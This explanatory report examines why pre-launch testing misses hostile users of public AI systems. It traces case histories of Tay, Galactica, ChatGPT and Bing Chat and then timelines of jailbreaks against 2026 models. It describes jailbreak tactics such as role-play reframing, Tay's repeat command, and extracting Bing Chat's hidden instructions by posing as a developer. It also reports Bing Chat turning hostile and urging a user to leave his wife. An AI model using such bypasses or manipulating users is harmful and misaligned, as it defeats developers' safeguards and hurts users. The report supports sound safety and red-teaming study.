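# Why testing before launch underestimates hostile users of public AI systems

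## What is tested before launch, and what do public users add?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems test them before release. They check quality, such as whether a chatbot gets its facts right, and misuse, meaning whether someone can get the system to insult people, leak private data or help with a crime. Members of the public have still found ways to misuse new systems within hours or days of launch, from Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016 and its search assistant Bing Chat in 2023 to the most capable models of 2026. Some developers expected this and launched anyway, while others did not foresee it.

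Most of these systems are built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to write a reply to a prompt (whatever the user types or attaches). A hostile user is anyone who deliberately tries to make such a system do something its developer meant to prevent, whatever the motive. This includes both a fraudster and a student who wants a funny screenshot.

### Safeguards and exploits

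A safeguard is anything a developer does to stop misuse. Developers train the model itself to refuse certain requests, and they add filters, monitoring and, for persistent offenders, account bans. One important kind of filter is the safety classifier, a separate automated system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the released model's tests and safeguards, describes a two-stage version. A fast classifier checks only whether a conversation touches on cybersecurity or on biology and chemistry. If it does, a slower model compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if it is high-risk. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took a different approach with Claude Fable 5. Risky requests in several fields went automatically to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases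 Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

Classifiers block some harmless requests and miss some dangerous ones. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block a band of harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Security professionals bear much of the burden, because looking for flaws in one's own software resembles looking for them in somebody else's.

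An exploit is any repeatable way of making a system misbehave. The best-known kind is the jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Suppose a developer has trained a supermarket's cooking assistant to talk only about food. A customer who notices that it will review films set in restaurants has found a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one specific behaviour. Developers worry far more about universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of forbidden requests, such as a trick of phrasing that gets the assistant to discuss films, football and tax returns.

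Prompt injection is text in a model's input that overrides the instructions of its developer or user. Suppose a customer asks a cooking assistant to summarise a recipe from a website. The site's owner has hidden a line in the page that tells any AI reading it to finish with a poem about cats, so the customer receives a recipe and a poem. OpenAI calls this the indirect form. In the direct form, the user tries to override the developer's instructions. The indirect form matters more as models begin to read email and make purchases, because the attacker never has to open the product.

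### The steps before a launch

Testing usually begins with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of requests with a scoring rule. The developer's own staff run most of them, looking for harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports one such test, in which GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts in cybersecurity, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison may overstate the improvement, because OpenAI builds fixed sets of this kind by running attacking programs against its past models and so expects those models to score badly. As a check, half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests come from an attacker that played no part in Astra's training. Even so, a fixed set contains only attacks that people or programs have already produced.

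A red team goes further by attacking a system to find its failures, and it can change tactics when an attack fails. It may consist of people or automated attackers, and much of this work now runs without people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes an in-house attacker, a language model without safeguards, that plays the part of a human red teamer. It can call its target up to 400 times in a session, receives a signal whenever the safeguards block it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try another path. A program then checks whether the attack reached its goal, such as encrypting a mock victim's files. SC Media reported that attacks in sessions of this length succeeded 5.4% of the time against the earlier Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic called most of the tasks simple and unlike real use.

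OpenAI reported that one part of its automated search used about 200,000 GPU-hours, or about 23 years on a single graphics chip. That figure excludes the computing power used by the attacking programs. OpenAI's red teamers could also read the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, which no customer can do. They found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write attack software, and OpenAI added countermeasures.

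Outside experts test the system next, or at the same time. OpenAI has used them since the launch of its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). For Fable 5.1, the firm Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce attacks on publicly documented software flaws. A second firm, 10a Labs, ran more than 6,700 prompts. A third, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker on 200 harmful or ambiguous questions and got useful answers to two. Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak but reported eleven possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that one was permitted use and that the other ten relied on requests its policy allows individually. In four of those ten sessions, the testers produced a working attack with the help of a second, weaker model. Whether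 those four count as failures of the safeguards depends on a policy that Anthropic itself wrote and applied.

OpenAI hired four private firms to look for jailbreaks in Astra that unlock forbidden behaviour without reducing the model's skill. It gave them more feedback than an ordinary customer gets, including which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. None of the firms found a jailbreak that met the criteria. The nonprofit SecureBio separately tested the biological safeguards, which refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse and let through 95.3% of the harmless ones.

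Some developers also run private trials. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited set of partners for defensive security work instead of releasing it generally, and planned to use the findings for later models. Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, reached the public about two months later. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. It also used more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff to simulate how often Astra would overstep its instructions, and warned that the results reflect use inside the company better than use outside it. These trials reveal what goes wrong in ordinary work, but the developer knows the participants, and few of them have any reason to attack the product.

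As the last step before launch, the developer's own leadership decides whether to release the model. Anthropic takes input from outside evaluators into account. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened and tested safeguards, and then judged the remaining risk acceptable. Developers rarely seem to stop a launch altogether. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six red-teaming exercises, including those for Bing Chat and OpenAI's GPT-4. All six found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release. The researchers suspect a conflict of interest: an internal team may never recommend blocking a launch, and an external team that would recommend it usually lacks the power to block it. Mythos Preview is a later exception, although Anthropic's stated reason was the model's increased capability,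 not a failed test.

### What counts as red teaming

The term "red team" dates from the 1960s, when the US military used it in modelling Soviet behaviour, but its meaning in AI is much looser. A 2023 US executive order defined AI red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws, often in a controlled environment. Feffer and colleagues objected that this leaves open which flaws matter, who should look for them and with what resources, and what should happen to the findings. They compared their six cases with 104 research papers and found no agreed purpose, scope, team or reporting standard. Some organisations ran a single round and others many. In two cases experts worked for six or seven months before release, while crowdworkers, people hired online for short tasks, had 30 to 50 minutes per task. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of harmful output.

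Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red teaming as the answer to every risk "verges on security theater", but in all six cases it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Their evidence was limited to what companies chose to disclose.

Reporting has improved since then. The system cards of 2026 give the number of prompts, the hours of work and the kind of access testers had. But Anthropic reports testers' hours and requests, while OpenAI reports chip-hours and a count of firms, so a reader cannot easily tell which company tried harder. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming inside organisations, listed unclear procedures and limited collaboration with users among the unresolved problems.

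Common testing methods are arriving mostly as guidance and drafts. In October 2026 the software-security group OWASP published its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), which has eight phases, from planning to reporting and repair. International standards bodies began work on a specification in April 2025. Its planned scope includes definitions, objectives and methods, according to the Serbian standards body's entry, ISS's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*. Hamin (2026) proposes shared terms for attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a draft written on behalf of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST (2026) is taking comments on it until 18 December.

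Developers also lack an agreed way to rate what a red team finds. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that an outsider claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was not a real one. In July 2026 Anthropic proposed a draft scale from 0 to 4 for jailbreaks in cybersecurity. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort an attack then requires, and how easily an attacker can obtain the method. Quartz (2026) named Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the partners in that work.

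### What the public adds

The most obvious difference after launch is the number of people. A public bug bounty for Fable 5, which offered to pay outsiders who reported flaws, drew about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of effort, according to SC Media. It produced two narrow jailbreaks and no universal one. Ten thousand people who each try a new chatbot for six minutes also spend 1,000 hours on it. Their hours are worth less than those of a specialist who can see the safeguards at work, but nobody has to pay for more of them, and a large enough crowd will find failures too rare for a small team to encounter.

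Public users differ from one another more than the members of any testing team do. In the cases that Feffer and colleagues studied, crowdworkers under time pressure kept returning to whichever kind of harm was easiest to produce, and harder kinds could go untested. Experts went deeper into the risks that their own backgrounds suggested. The researchers found no crowd that had both open-ended instructions and ample resources. After launch, the public is roughly such a crowd, and it has no deadline, so a user who fails once can try again months later.

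What counts as success depends on the attacker's motive. Contracted testers look for what they are contracted to find. OpenAI's four firms, for example, had to find jailbreaks that left the model skilled enough to do serious damage. Someone who wants an embarrassing screenshot can succeed with a much less serious failure, which the testing programme may not have looked for.

Users also copy one another. A tester reports a working method to the developer, who fixes the flaw, but a user may post it where thousands of people can repeat it without any skill of their own. The methods need not be sophisticated. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* cites research that combined simple, publicly available techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models.

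Finally, the public uses a system in its real environment. Tay learned from strangers on a social network, and Bing Chat read live web pages that anyone could write. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that most red teaming looks for flaws in a single model and overlooks what emerges when models, users and their environment interact. This criticism does not apply to every team. Microsoft's red team, which drew on more than 100 products for *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), tries to imitate real attacks on whole systems. But testers can imitate a social network only to the extent that they can imagine what people there will do.

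### Three meanings of "underestimate"

Saying that a developer underestimated hostile users can mean three things, each with a different remedy. In the example of the cooking assistant and the hidden line about cats, the developer may never have thought that a web page could carry instructions, and a wider mix of testers might have helped. Or the developer may have known about the danger but expected one case a year and got fifty in the first week. The forecast was then wrong, and more testers would help only if their results improved it. Or the developer may have expected the cat poems, decided that they did little harm, and launched. This last case isn't an underestimate, but whether the developer was right to accept the risk is open to argument, particularly if other people bear the harm.

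Pre-launch documents can often separate the first meaning from the other two, because a developer who described a failure in advance had evidently thought of it. By that standard, the leading developers of 2026 did foresee jailbreaks. OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model of the current type, and aims to make finding them take a lot of time and resources. Anthropic takes the same view and says it stated this clearly when it released Fable 5. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that it says supports a move to continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems.

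It is harder to tell whether a developer misjudged a risk or accepted it. Anthropic warned that people would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually, but it gave no date, so the warning can hardly be wrong about how soon they would be found. A single launch can also involve both misjudgement and acceptance. According to AI Frontiers, an alleged narrow jailbreak led the US government to shut down access to Fable 5 days after its release. Anthropic had accepted that narrow jailbreaks would occur, but whether it expected a government to respond to one by shutting down access is a separate question.

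## What happened when Tay, Galactica, ChatGPT and Bing Chat were released?

Hostile users caused only some of the problems that followed the release of these four systems. Tay sent its first tweet on the morning of 23 March 2016 and was offline about sixteen hours later. Galactica, a scientific language model from Meta, was available as a public demo for two to three days in November 2022. ChatGPT was released two weeks later, and Bing Chat in February 2023. Both stayed up, although users got past each one's safeguards within about a day.

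### Tay, March 2016

Microsoft built Tay to chat like an American aged 18 to 24, partly as entertainment and partly as research into conversation. Tay could tell jokes, play games and comment on photographs. Microsoft wanted it to improve by learning from the people who wrote to it. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016), a study of how Twitter users reacted to Tay, reports that Tay's technology came from XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot with millions of users in China.

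Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, described Tay's testing in Microsoft's apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He said his team had run user studies with diverse groups, put in "a lot of filtering" and stress-tested Tay under various conditions. The blogger Hobson noted that the team had also cleaned and filtered the public data behind Tay.

Tay's filters had gaps. Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog that reconstructed the day from tweets and forum posts, found a rule that handled questions about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the video-game industry. But Fortune (2016) reported that Microsoft had apparently set no automatic filter on particular words, including racist labels and common swear words. Tay went on to call Zoe Quinn, a game developer whom Gamergate had targeted, a "whore".

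Microsoft expected the public to make Tay better. It advertised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it, and Lee wrote that the team "expected to learn more" from wider use.

By 11:00 on launch day a thread about Tay had opened on /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan whose users enjoy provoking people. For almost six hours they goaded Tay more or less at random, with no sign that they knew how it worked, which amused them but gave them little control over it. Then, at about 16:50, a Twitter user accidentally discovered an undocumented function that made Tay post any phrase it was told to repeat. Five minutes later somebody posted instructions on 4chan, with an example showing that they worked. From then on anyone could publish any sentence they chose under Microsoft's name.

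That function accounts for many of the worst tweets. The Verge searched more than 96,000 of Tay's tweets, in a report that Zeus News reproduced, and concluded that many of the nastiest simply copied users. Tay generated other offensive tweets itself. When a reporter for MIT Technology Review teased Tay for failing to answer a question about pop music, it replied with a remark about rape and Taylor Swift. When another user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay's answer linked Gervais, totalitarianism, Hitler and atheism. Exploring Possibility Space attributed this answer to ordinary sentence generation that had connected related words in the wrong way. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* similarly attributed Tay's remarks on the Holocaust to a program that associated words with little grasp of context. In other cases, described by Neff and Nagy, Tay generated the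 words but users chose the subject, by sending it pictures to draw out comments about Hitler.

It is hard to say how large each group was. Trolls mostly circulated screenshots, which could leave out the message Tay was answering, and Microsoft deleted many of the originals.

Tay's racist tweets may have come mostly from its repeat function, although the popular account is that Twitter users taught it to be racist. Exploring Possibility Space first argued that phrases entered through this function became part of Tay's vocabulary. The author then looked for later tweets that reused such phrases, found none, and withdrew the claim. This isn't conclusive, because the author had no access to Tay's code. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes Tay as parroting users first and eventually generating charged conversations of its own, so learning may have played some part.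 But if the repeat function was mostly responsible, the flaw was an ordinary one. The author guessed that programmers had left the command in from an early stage of development and that quality control should have caught it. ALICE, a much older chatbot, had a similar command.

Microsoft's explanation changed over three days. An early statement, quoted by Snopes (2016), described Tay as a machine learning project and said some of its responses were inappropriate "as it learns". On Thursday a spokesperson blamed a "coordinated effort by some users". By Friday, Lee was describing a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" that had exploited a vulnerability. Posts on 4chan show that users did coordinate by sharing a method, but someone seems to have discovered that method by accident, and the reporter who teased Tay about pop music wasn't attacking it.

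Lee apologised for the "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" and took full responsibility for not foreseeing the attack. He wrote that his team had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". He said Microsoft would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. Tay came back a week later, and Microsoft quickly took it down again.

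Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, reject surprise as an excuse for Microsoft. They argue that software which changes in response to its users always has this sort of vulnerability, because its developers cannot know how it will turn out. In their view, Microsoft may not have foreseen this particular attack, but it should have known that Tay would do something it had not planned for. They had already written in 2008 that ignorance of an agent's eventual behaviour does not excuse the people who deploy it, and in 2011 that they preferred such agents to be "boringly predictable". They wanted developers to start with volunteers in a controlled setting, to be open about what they did not know, and to submit to review by something like the ethics boards that oversee university experiments on people.

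Their case against learning software depends on Tay's learning having been at fault, and that part of the story has the thinnest evidence. A program that learned nothing would have failed in the same way if it had a repeat function. Their point about monitoring is stronger, because it holds whatever the cause. They call human monitoring in the first 24 hours a minimum professional standard and think it would have kept all the offensive tweets from the public. Azeem Azhar, a commentator on AI, suggested much the same at the time, along with a blacklist of words, and accepted that replies would be slower. This looks feasible. Tay sent some 96,000 tweets in sixteen hours, or about 100 a minute. A moderator who spent five seconds on each could clear twelve a minute, so eight or nine people at a time could have read everything before it went out.

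Miller and colleagues also noticed that Lee's account doesn't make clear why Microsoft took Tay down when it did. The company may have reacted to the tweets themselves, or only to the public's objections.

Bryson (2016), in *Bot authoring is not tool building*, wrote that Microsoft "certainly should have known better", since the established state of the art was higher, but credited it with taking responsibility for the mistake. Neff and Nagy examined 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different user, and found two broad reactions: some people saw Tay as the victim of a nasty public, and others saw it as a sign of technology out of control. They found neither view satisfactory and argued that Tay's behaviour came from the design, the users and the platform together. They also cited earlier evidence that people bully chatbots, including a 2001 study which found that users tended to dominate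 them, be rude to them and treat them as stupid. Microsoft therefore had reason to expect abuse from ordinary users as well as from people on 4chan.

### Galactica, November 2022

Meta put its language model Galactica on the web on 15 November 2022. Meta's researchers had trained it on 48 million papers, textbooks and lecture notes, plus reference works and scientific data. In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) described the model as a first step towards the next interface for accessing scientific knowledge, and suggested it could write literature reviews, encyclopedia articles and lecture notes on request. The website presented it as "a new interface to access and manipulate what we know about the universe".

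Galactica's published safety tests were benchmarks. One used 1,508 pairs of sentences, each with one sentence more stereotyped than the other. An unbiased model would prefer the stereotyped sentence half the time. Galactica preferred it 60.5% of the time, compared with 67.2% for a model from OpenAI and 69.5% for an earlier one from Meta. In a toxicity test, Galactica continued 5,000 opening phrases and produced much less offensive text than rival models. A third test consisted of 817 questions that invite false answers. The largest version of Galactica chose the true answer 26% of the time, compared with 21% and 19% for two comparable models. Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that 26% was still low, and wrote that some way of checking a model's output was critical before anybody built real products on it.

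The team had already measured the weakness that would make the demo fail. But its tests compared Galactica with other models, which didn't interest visitors to the website. The toxicity test scored continuations of 20 tokens, or roughly fifteen words, whereas the demo wrote whole articles under any title a visitor typed in.

Ross Taylor, who led the project, told Lambert in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents* that the team had raised the model's "temperature" for the demo, a setting that makes its choice of words more varied. This improved the prose but made the citations less accurate, so a model that cited well in the paper became prone to inventing references in public.

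Taylor has said that the team of seven or eight people was trying to keep up with far larger groups, and that a public demo would quickly show them what scientists wanted to ask. They knew the public might not be ready for it and took the risk. In a comment that Willison (2023) reproduced, Taylor wrote that the team had assumed in "good faith" that people would accept the model "warts and all", given four disclaimers about false output. He wrote that the team was overstretched and released a base model "without checks". A base model has learned to continue text but has had no further training in how to respond to people.

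Within hours users were posting racist and inaccurate articles, according to Gizmodo's *Meta AI Bot Contributed to Fake Research and Nonsense Before Being Pulled*. One, on linguistic prejudice, claimed that Black people have no language of their own. Another presented research on the benefits of eating crushed glass. Some users were plainly trying to provoke the system, since nobody would sincerely look up the benefits of eating glass. Taylor recalled that many visitors prompted the demo in "malicious" ways.

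The more damaging criticism came from people who used Galactica much as its website invited them to. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked it about subjects he knew. "In all cases, it was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative," he wrote. Vice reported that the model credited real researchers with papers that did not exist. Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022) described wrong dates and animal names in its output, which only a reader who knew the subject well would catch. Other readers may believe such errors, which makes them worse in one respect than the article about glass.

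Meta's list of blocked words also caused problems for Galactica. Researchers found that queries such as "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing. A scientist working on HIV could therefore get no answer, even though Galactica would write a full article for an absurd title that contained no blocked words. Taylor later said the blocking had caused its own backlash.

Meta took the demo down on Thursday 17 November but left the model available to researchers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it". Casual misuse describes the crushed glass example fairly well, but not Black's questions. LeCun also said that the abuse on Twitter had distressed the team. Joelle Pineau, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, gave a more careful defence a year later in an interview with VentureBeat (2023). She said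 that Galactica was a research project with a low-key release, and that it made things up less often than other models did. She also said that Meta had "probably misjudged" what people would expect, and took the demo down so that it would not mislead them. However, the website promised access to what we know about the universe, which is hard to reconcile with a low-key release. Taylor told Lambert that there were other reasons for the withdrawal that he might not be free to discuss, so the public explanations may be incomplete.

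Meta released its next language model, Llama, in February 2023 without a public demo, and researchers had to fill in a form to get it. Pineau said that Meta had also learned to publish guidance on responsible use. Taylor doubts that a better model would have saved Galactica, given Meta's reputation at the time, and the reception of ChatGPT, released two weeks after Galactica, gives his view some support.

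### ChatGPT, November 2022

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. It had trained the model using people's rankings of alternative answers, a method that had already reduced harmful output in its earlier models, and had added an automatic filter to warn about or block some unsafe content. OpenAI reported no red-team results in its announcement, but it warned that the model would sometimes comply with harmful requests and that the filter would miss some unsafe content and flag some safe content. It also acknowledged that the model gave false answers and, as VentureBeat noted, called the problem "challenging" to fix. OpenAI's staff expected the model to misbehave at times, but they also expected a modest reception.

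Users shared the first ChatGPT jailbreaks on the day of its release. Most worked by reframing a request. A user would ask for a scene in a play instead of advice, or tell the model that it was only pretending, and the model would answer a request it had just refused. This took minutes and required no technical skill. By 2 December bloggers were publishing collections of methods that worked. On 4 December Steven Piantadosi, a cognitive scientist at Berkeley, asked for a short program to judge from race and gender whether somebody would make a good scientist. The program approved only white men, a prejudice that the model would probably have declined to state in prose.

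Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Piantadosi by asking him to mark such answers with the thumbs-down button and help the company improve. OpenAI took much the same approach throughout the launch, leaving the service running, collecting examples and changing the model every few weeks. Several of the best-known jailbreaks soon stopped working, and users adapted them. In mid-December a prompt for making ChatGPT play a second chatbot without rules appeared on Reddit, and by early February its users had reached version 5.0. The safeguards had also been turning away harmless questions, so OpenAI's update of 15 December made the model less likely to refuse.

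Ordinary users ran into a different problem. On 5 December Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, temporarily banned answers written with ChatGPT. Too many of them looked right but were wrong, and people could produce them faster than volunteers could check them. The people posting them were mostly trying to help, or to appear helpful. Meta had withdrawn Galactica's public demo over a similar fault. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its release.

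### Bing Chat, February 2023

Microsoft announced a chatbot in its search engine Bing on 7 February 2023, the day after Google had announced a rival. It ran on an early version of GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, and could read current web pages. Microsoft and OpenAI had begun red teaming that model in the late summer of 2022, and Microsoft had tested an earlier version of the chatbot with users in Asia. At first Microsoft offered the full product only to people on a waiting list, which more than a million people joined within two days.

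On 8 February, Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford University, used direct prompt injection to extract Bing Chat's hidden instructions, the rules that Microsoft had placed ahead of every conversation. They gave the chatbot's internal name, Sydney, and told it not to reveal that name or the rules themselves. The next day Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, obtained the same list by posing as a developer at OpenAI. This suggested that the chatbot had not made the rules up, and Microsoft later confirmed that they were genuine. Liu's method stopped working within days, but he found another.

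The leak embarrassed Microsoft but hurt nobody. The conversations that users began posting a few days later worried people more. When one user asked when the new *Avatar* film was showing, Bing Chat insisted that the year was still 2022 and the film was not out yet. After the user corrected it, it accused the user of being rude and asked for an apology. When von Hagen asked what it thought of him, it found his posts about the leaked rules on the web and told him that he was a threat to its security. On the evening of 14 February, Kevin Roose, a columnist for the *New York Times*, talked to it for about two hours. It told him that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Roose had deliberately pushed it by asking about its hidden desires, but he tried to change the subject once the declarations of love began.

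Microsoft published a review of the first week on 15 February, the day before Roose's article. Users had given 71% of the chatbot's answers a thumbs-up. But in sessions of 15 or more questions, it could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its intended tone. Microsoft explained that a long conversation could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model tended to reflect the tone of the person writing to it. It thought most people would never see this, because it took a lot of prompting. It also admitted that it had not fully anticipated people chatting with a search engine for entertainment.

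Two days later Microsoft limited Bing Chat to five exchanges per session and fifty per day. The company said that most people found their answer within five exchanges, and that only about 1% of conversations ran to more than fifty messages. On 21 February it raised the limits to six and sixty, after complaints from users who had liked the longer conversations. The limit was a crude remedy because it ended most conversations before the model turned hostile, without changing its tendency to do so, and it applied to friendly users as well as those trying to provoke the model.

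### Attacks, ordinary use and known failures

The four launches produced at least eight distinct failures, and in several of them hostile and ordinary use overlapped.

| Failure | How it came about | Was the type known before launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Tay posts whatever users dictate | Attack | Yes. Older chatbots had a repeat command |
| Tay writes offensive replies of its own | Goading, but also mild teasing and plain questions | Yes. Microsoft had prepared filters for it |
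| Galactica invents facts and papers | Ordinary use | Yes. Taylor and colleagues had measured low truthfulness |
| Galactica writes articles on absurd or hateful premises | Mostly provocation | Yes. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had made offensive statements that August |
| ChatGPT complies with forbidden requests | Attack | Yes. OpenAI warned of it on the day |
| ChatGPT gives false answers | Ordinary use | Yes. OpenAI warned of it on the day |
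| Bing Chat reveals its hidden instructions | Attack | Yes. Researchers had demonstrated prompt injection in September 2022 |
| Bing Chat turns hostile | Provocation and ordinary use | In part. Microsoft had not expected such long conversations |

Hardly anything in the last column was new. Bing Chat's hostility came closest to being new, but a user in India had complained of rude replies in November 2022. Lee's "critical oversight" is the clearest admission that a developer had not thought of an attack, but Microsoft overlooked only one command in one product, and both rudeness to chatbots and commands of that sort had been around for years. The developers seem to have more often misjudged how many people would run into a known fault, or how much anyone would mind.

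How much people minded a model's errors depended heavily on what its developer had promised. Galactica and ChatGPT both wrote fluent falsehoods. Meta had presented Galactica as a way to reach scientific knowledge, and scientists judged it by that standard, while OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a chatbot to try out and listed its faults in the announcement. This explanation fits the complaints that Black and others made, but it is incomplete, because Galactica also carried disclaimers and Meta was a less popular company.

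The problems also had different causes, so adding hostile testers would have helped more with some systems than others. They might well have found Tay's repeat function, and they would have found ChatGPT's jailbreaks, which OpenAI expected anyway. But they would have been the wrong people to test Galactica. A red team looking for slurs could have spent a week on it without noticing its factual errors, while a few scientists asking about their own work would probably have noticed them in an afternoon.

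## How soon after launch does the first exploit spread?

Users got past the safeguards of ChatGPT and Bing Chat within about a day of launch. Since then, headlines have described many new models as jailbroken in minutes or on the first day. These figures measure different things, and outsiders have confirmed few of the recent ones.

### Defining the measure

The time to the first exploit is best measured from the day strangers can use a system, even if they have had to queue or pay for it. "Launch" can also mean the announcement, the first access for invited users or the day when anyone can sign up. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the model went first to selected organisations, and OpenAI promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and developers "in the coming days". Someone who broke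 its safeguards a week after the announcement might have had the model for only part of that week. Counting from open access would put Bing Chat's first exploit before its launch, because Kevin Liu extracted its hidden instructions while Microsoft was still admitting people from a waiting list.

The timing depends more on what counts as an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds a third grade, the minor jailbreak, to narrow and universal jailbreaks. A minor jailbreak gets a request past the classifiers, but usually only a request that falls within the safety margin. People who publicly claim a jailbreak seldom state its grade.

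People who find exploits also differ in what they share. The 4chan post about Tay's repeat function let anyone use it, but posting only screenshots of a jailbreak spreads the news without the method. Most published timings are based on the first claim that other people picked up, whether or not it included the method.

### One launch, four answers

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its first exploit came a few hours, about a day, up to three days or at least three weeks later, depending on what counts as an exploit.

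The shortest figure comes from 0DIN, a company that pays outside researchers for jailbreaks and catalogues them. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, wrote on the company's site that 0DIN had run its whole catalogue against Fable 5 and that 11 jailbreaks worked within hours of the release. None needed new research. But the announcement did not include the methods, so the public could not copy them from it.

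The first public claim of a jailbreak came about a day after launch. A pseudonymous hacker called Pliny the Liberator, well known for jailbreaks, announced on the social network X that they had "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Pliny said the attack used several AI agents and had produced useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. Pliny also posted screenshots and what were supposedly the model's hidden instructions.

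Anthropic examined the examples and replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained general information that was already public. The mix-up over models may have happened because a screenshot doesn't always show whether Fable 5 or its fallback, Claude Opus 4.8, answered. Anthropic also said that Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after a refusal, which is possible with nearly all language models. In its view, a real jailbreak would have to get past the separate classifiers and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. It reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had done this.

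This definition is narrow. Training a model to refuse is also a safeguard, so talking it out of a refusal is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, even if the answer is harmless. Three weeks later, Anthropic itself defined jailbreaks as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, and classed those reported against Fable 5 by then as minor. The company accepted that Fable 5 had written some of Pliny's answers, so the time is about a day under the broad definition.

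Researchers at Amazon found a different method, which the US government knew about by 12 June. It led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. People disagreed about whether this was a jailbreak. Simon Willison's blog page *15 posts tagged "jailbreaking"* quotes Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who had read the government's report. She said that Fable 5 refused to review some code for security problems but agreed to repair it, and that the researchers then carried out several more steps by hand. She thought the model was doing defensive work as intended. Anthropic called it a borderline case and found that many less capable models could identify the same flaws.

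Fable 5 had no known universal jailbreak, the strictest standard for an exploit, as of 30 June, three weeks after its launch. But the public had only about three days to attack it, because Anthropic suspended the model for all users on 12 June after a government order. Expert testers kept working on it after the suspension.

### Launches from 2016 to 2026

A few people account for most of the recent claims. Pliny, who made the claim against Fable 5, also made early claims against GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, and gpt-oss, a pair of downloadable models that OpenAI released in August 2025. The four-hour figure for GPT-4o appears in the blog post *The man who breaks every AI in hours* (apurvns.pages.dev), which credits VentureBeat. Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025) covered the claim against gpt-oss.

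Aim Intelligence, a security firm in Seoul, claimed to have jailbroken Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The Technology Express' *Researchers Jailbreak Gemini 3 Pro in Minutes, Raising Safety Alarms* put the time for Gemini at five minutes. Intelligibberish's *Claude Opus 4.6 Jailbroken in 30 Minutes, Produced Bioweapon Instructions* (2026) put the time for Claude at 30 minutes. A third finder, the security firm NeuralTrust, jailbroke GPT-5 within 24 hours, according to Çelebi's *Prompts behind the day one GPT-5 jailbreak* (2025). These six times therefore reflect how quickly three practised finders work and publish, and an ordinary user might take much longer.

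Attackers sometimes have an exploit before a model launches. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In their tests, attackers with little skill got past the model's safeguards 98–100% of the time in every field, including cyberattacks and terrorism.

| System and launch | First widely shared exploit | Kind of exploit | Source | Confirmed by anyone else? |
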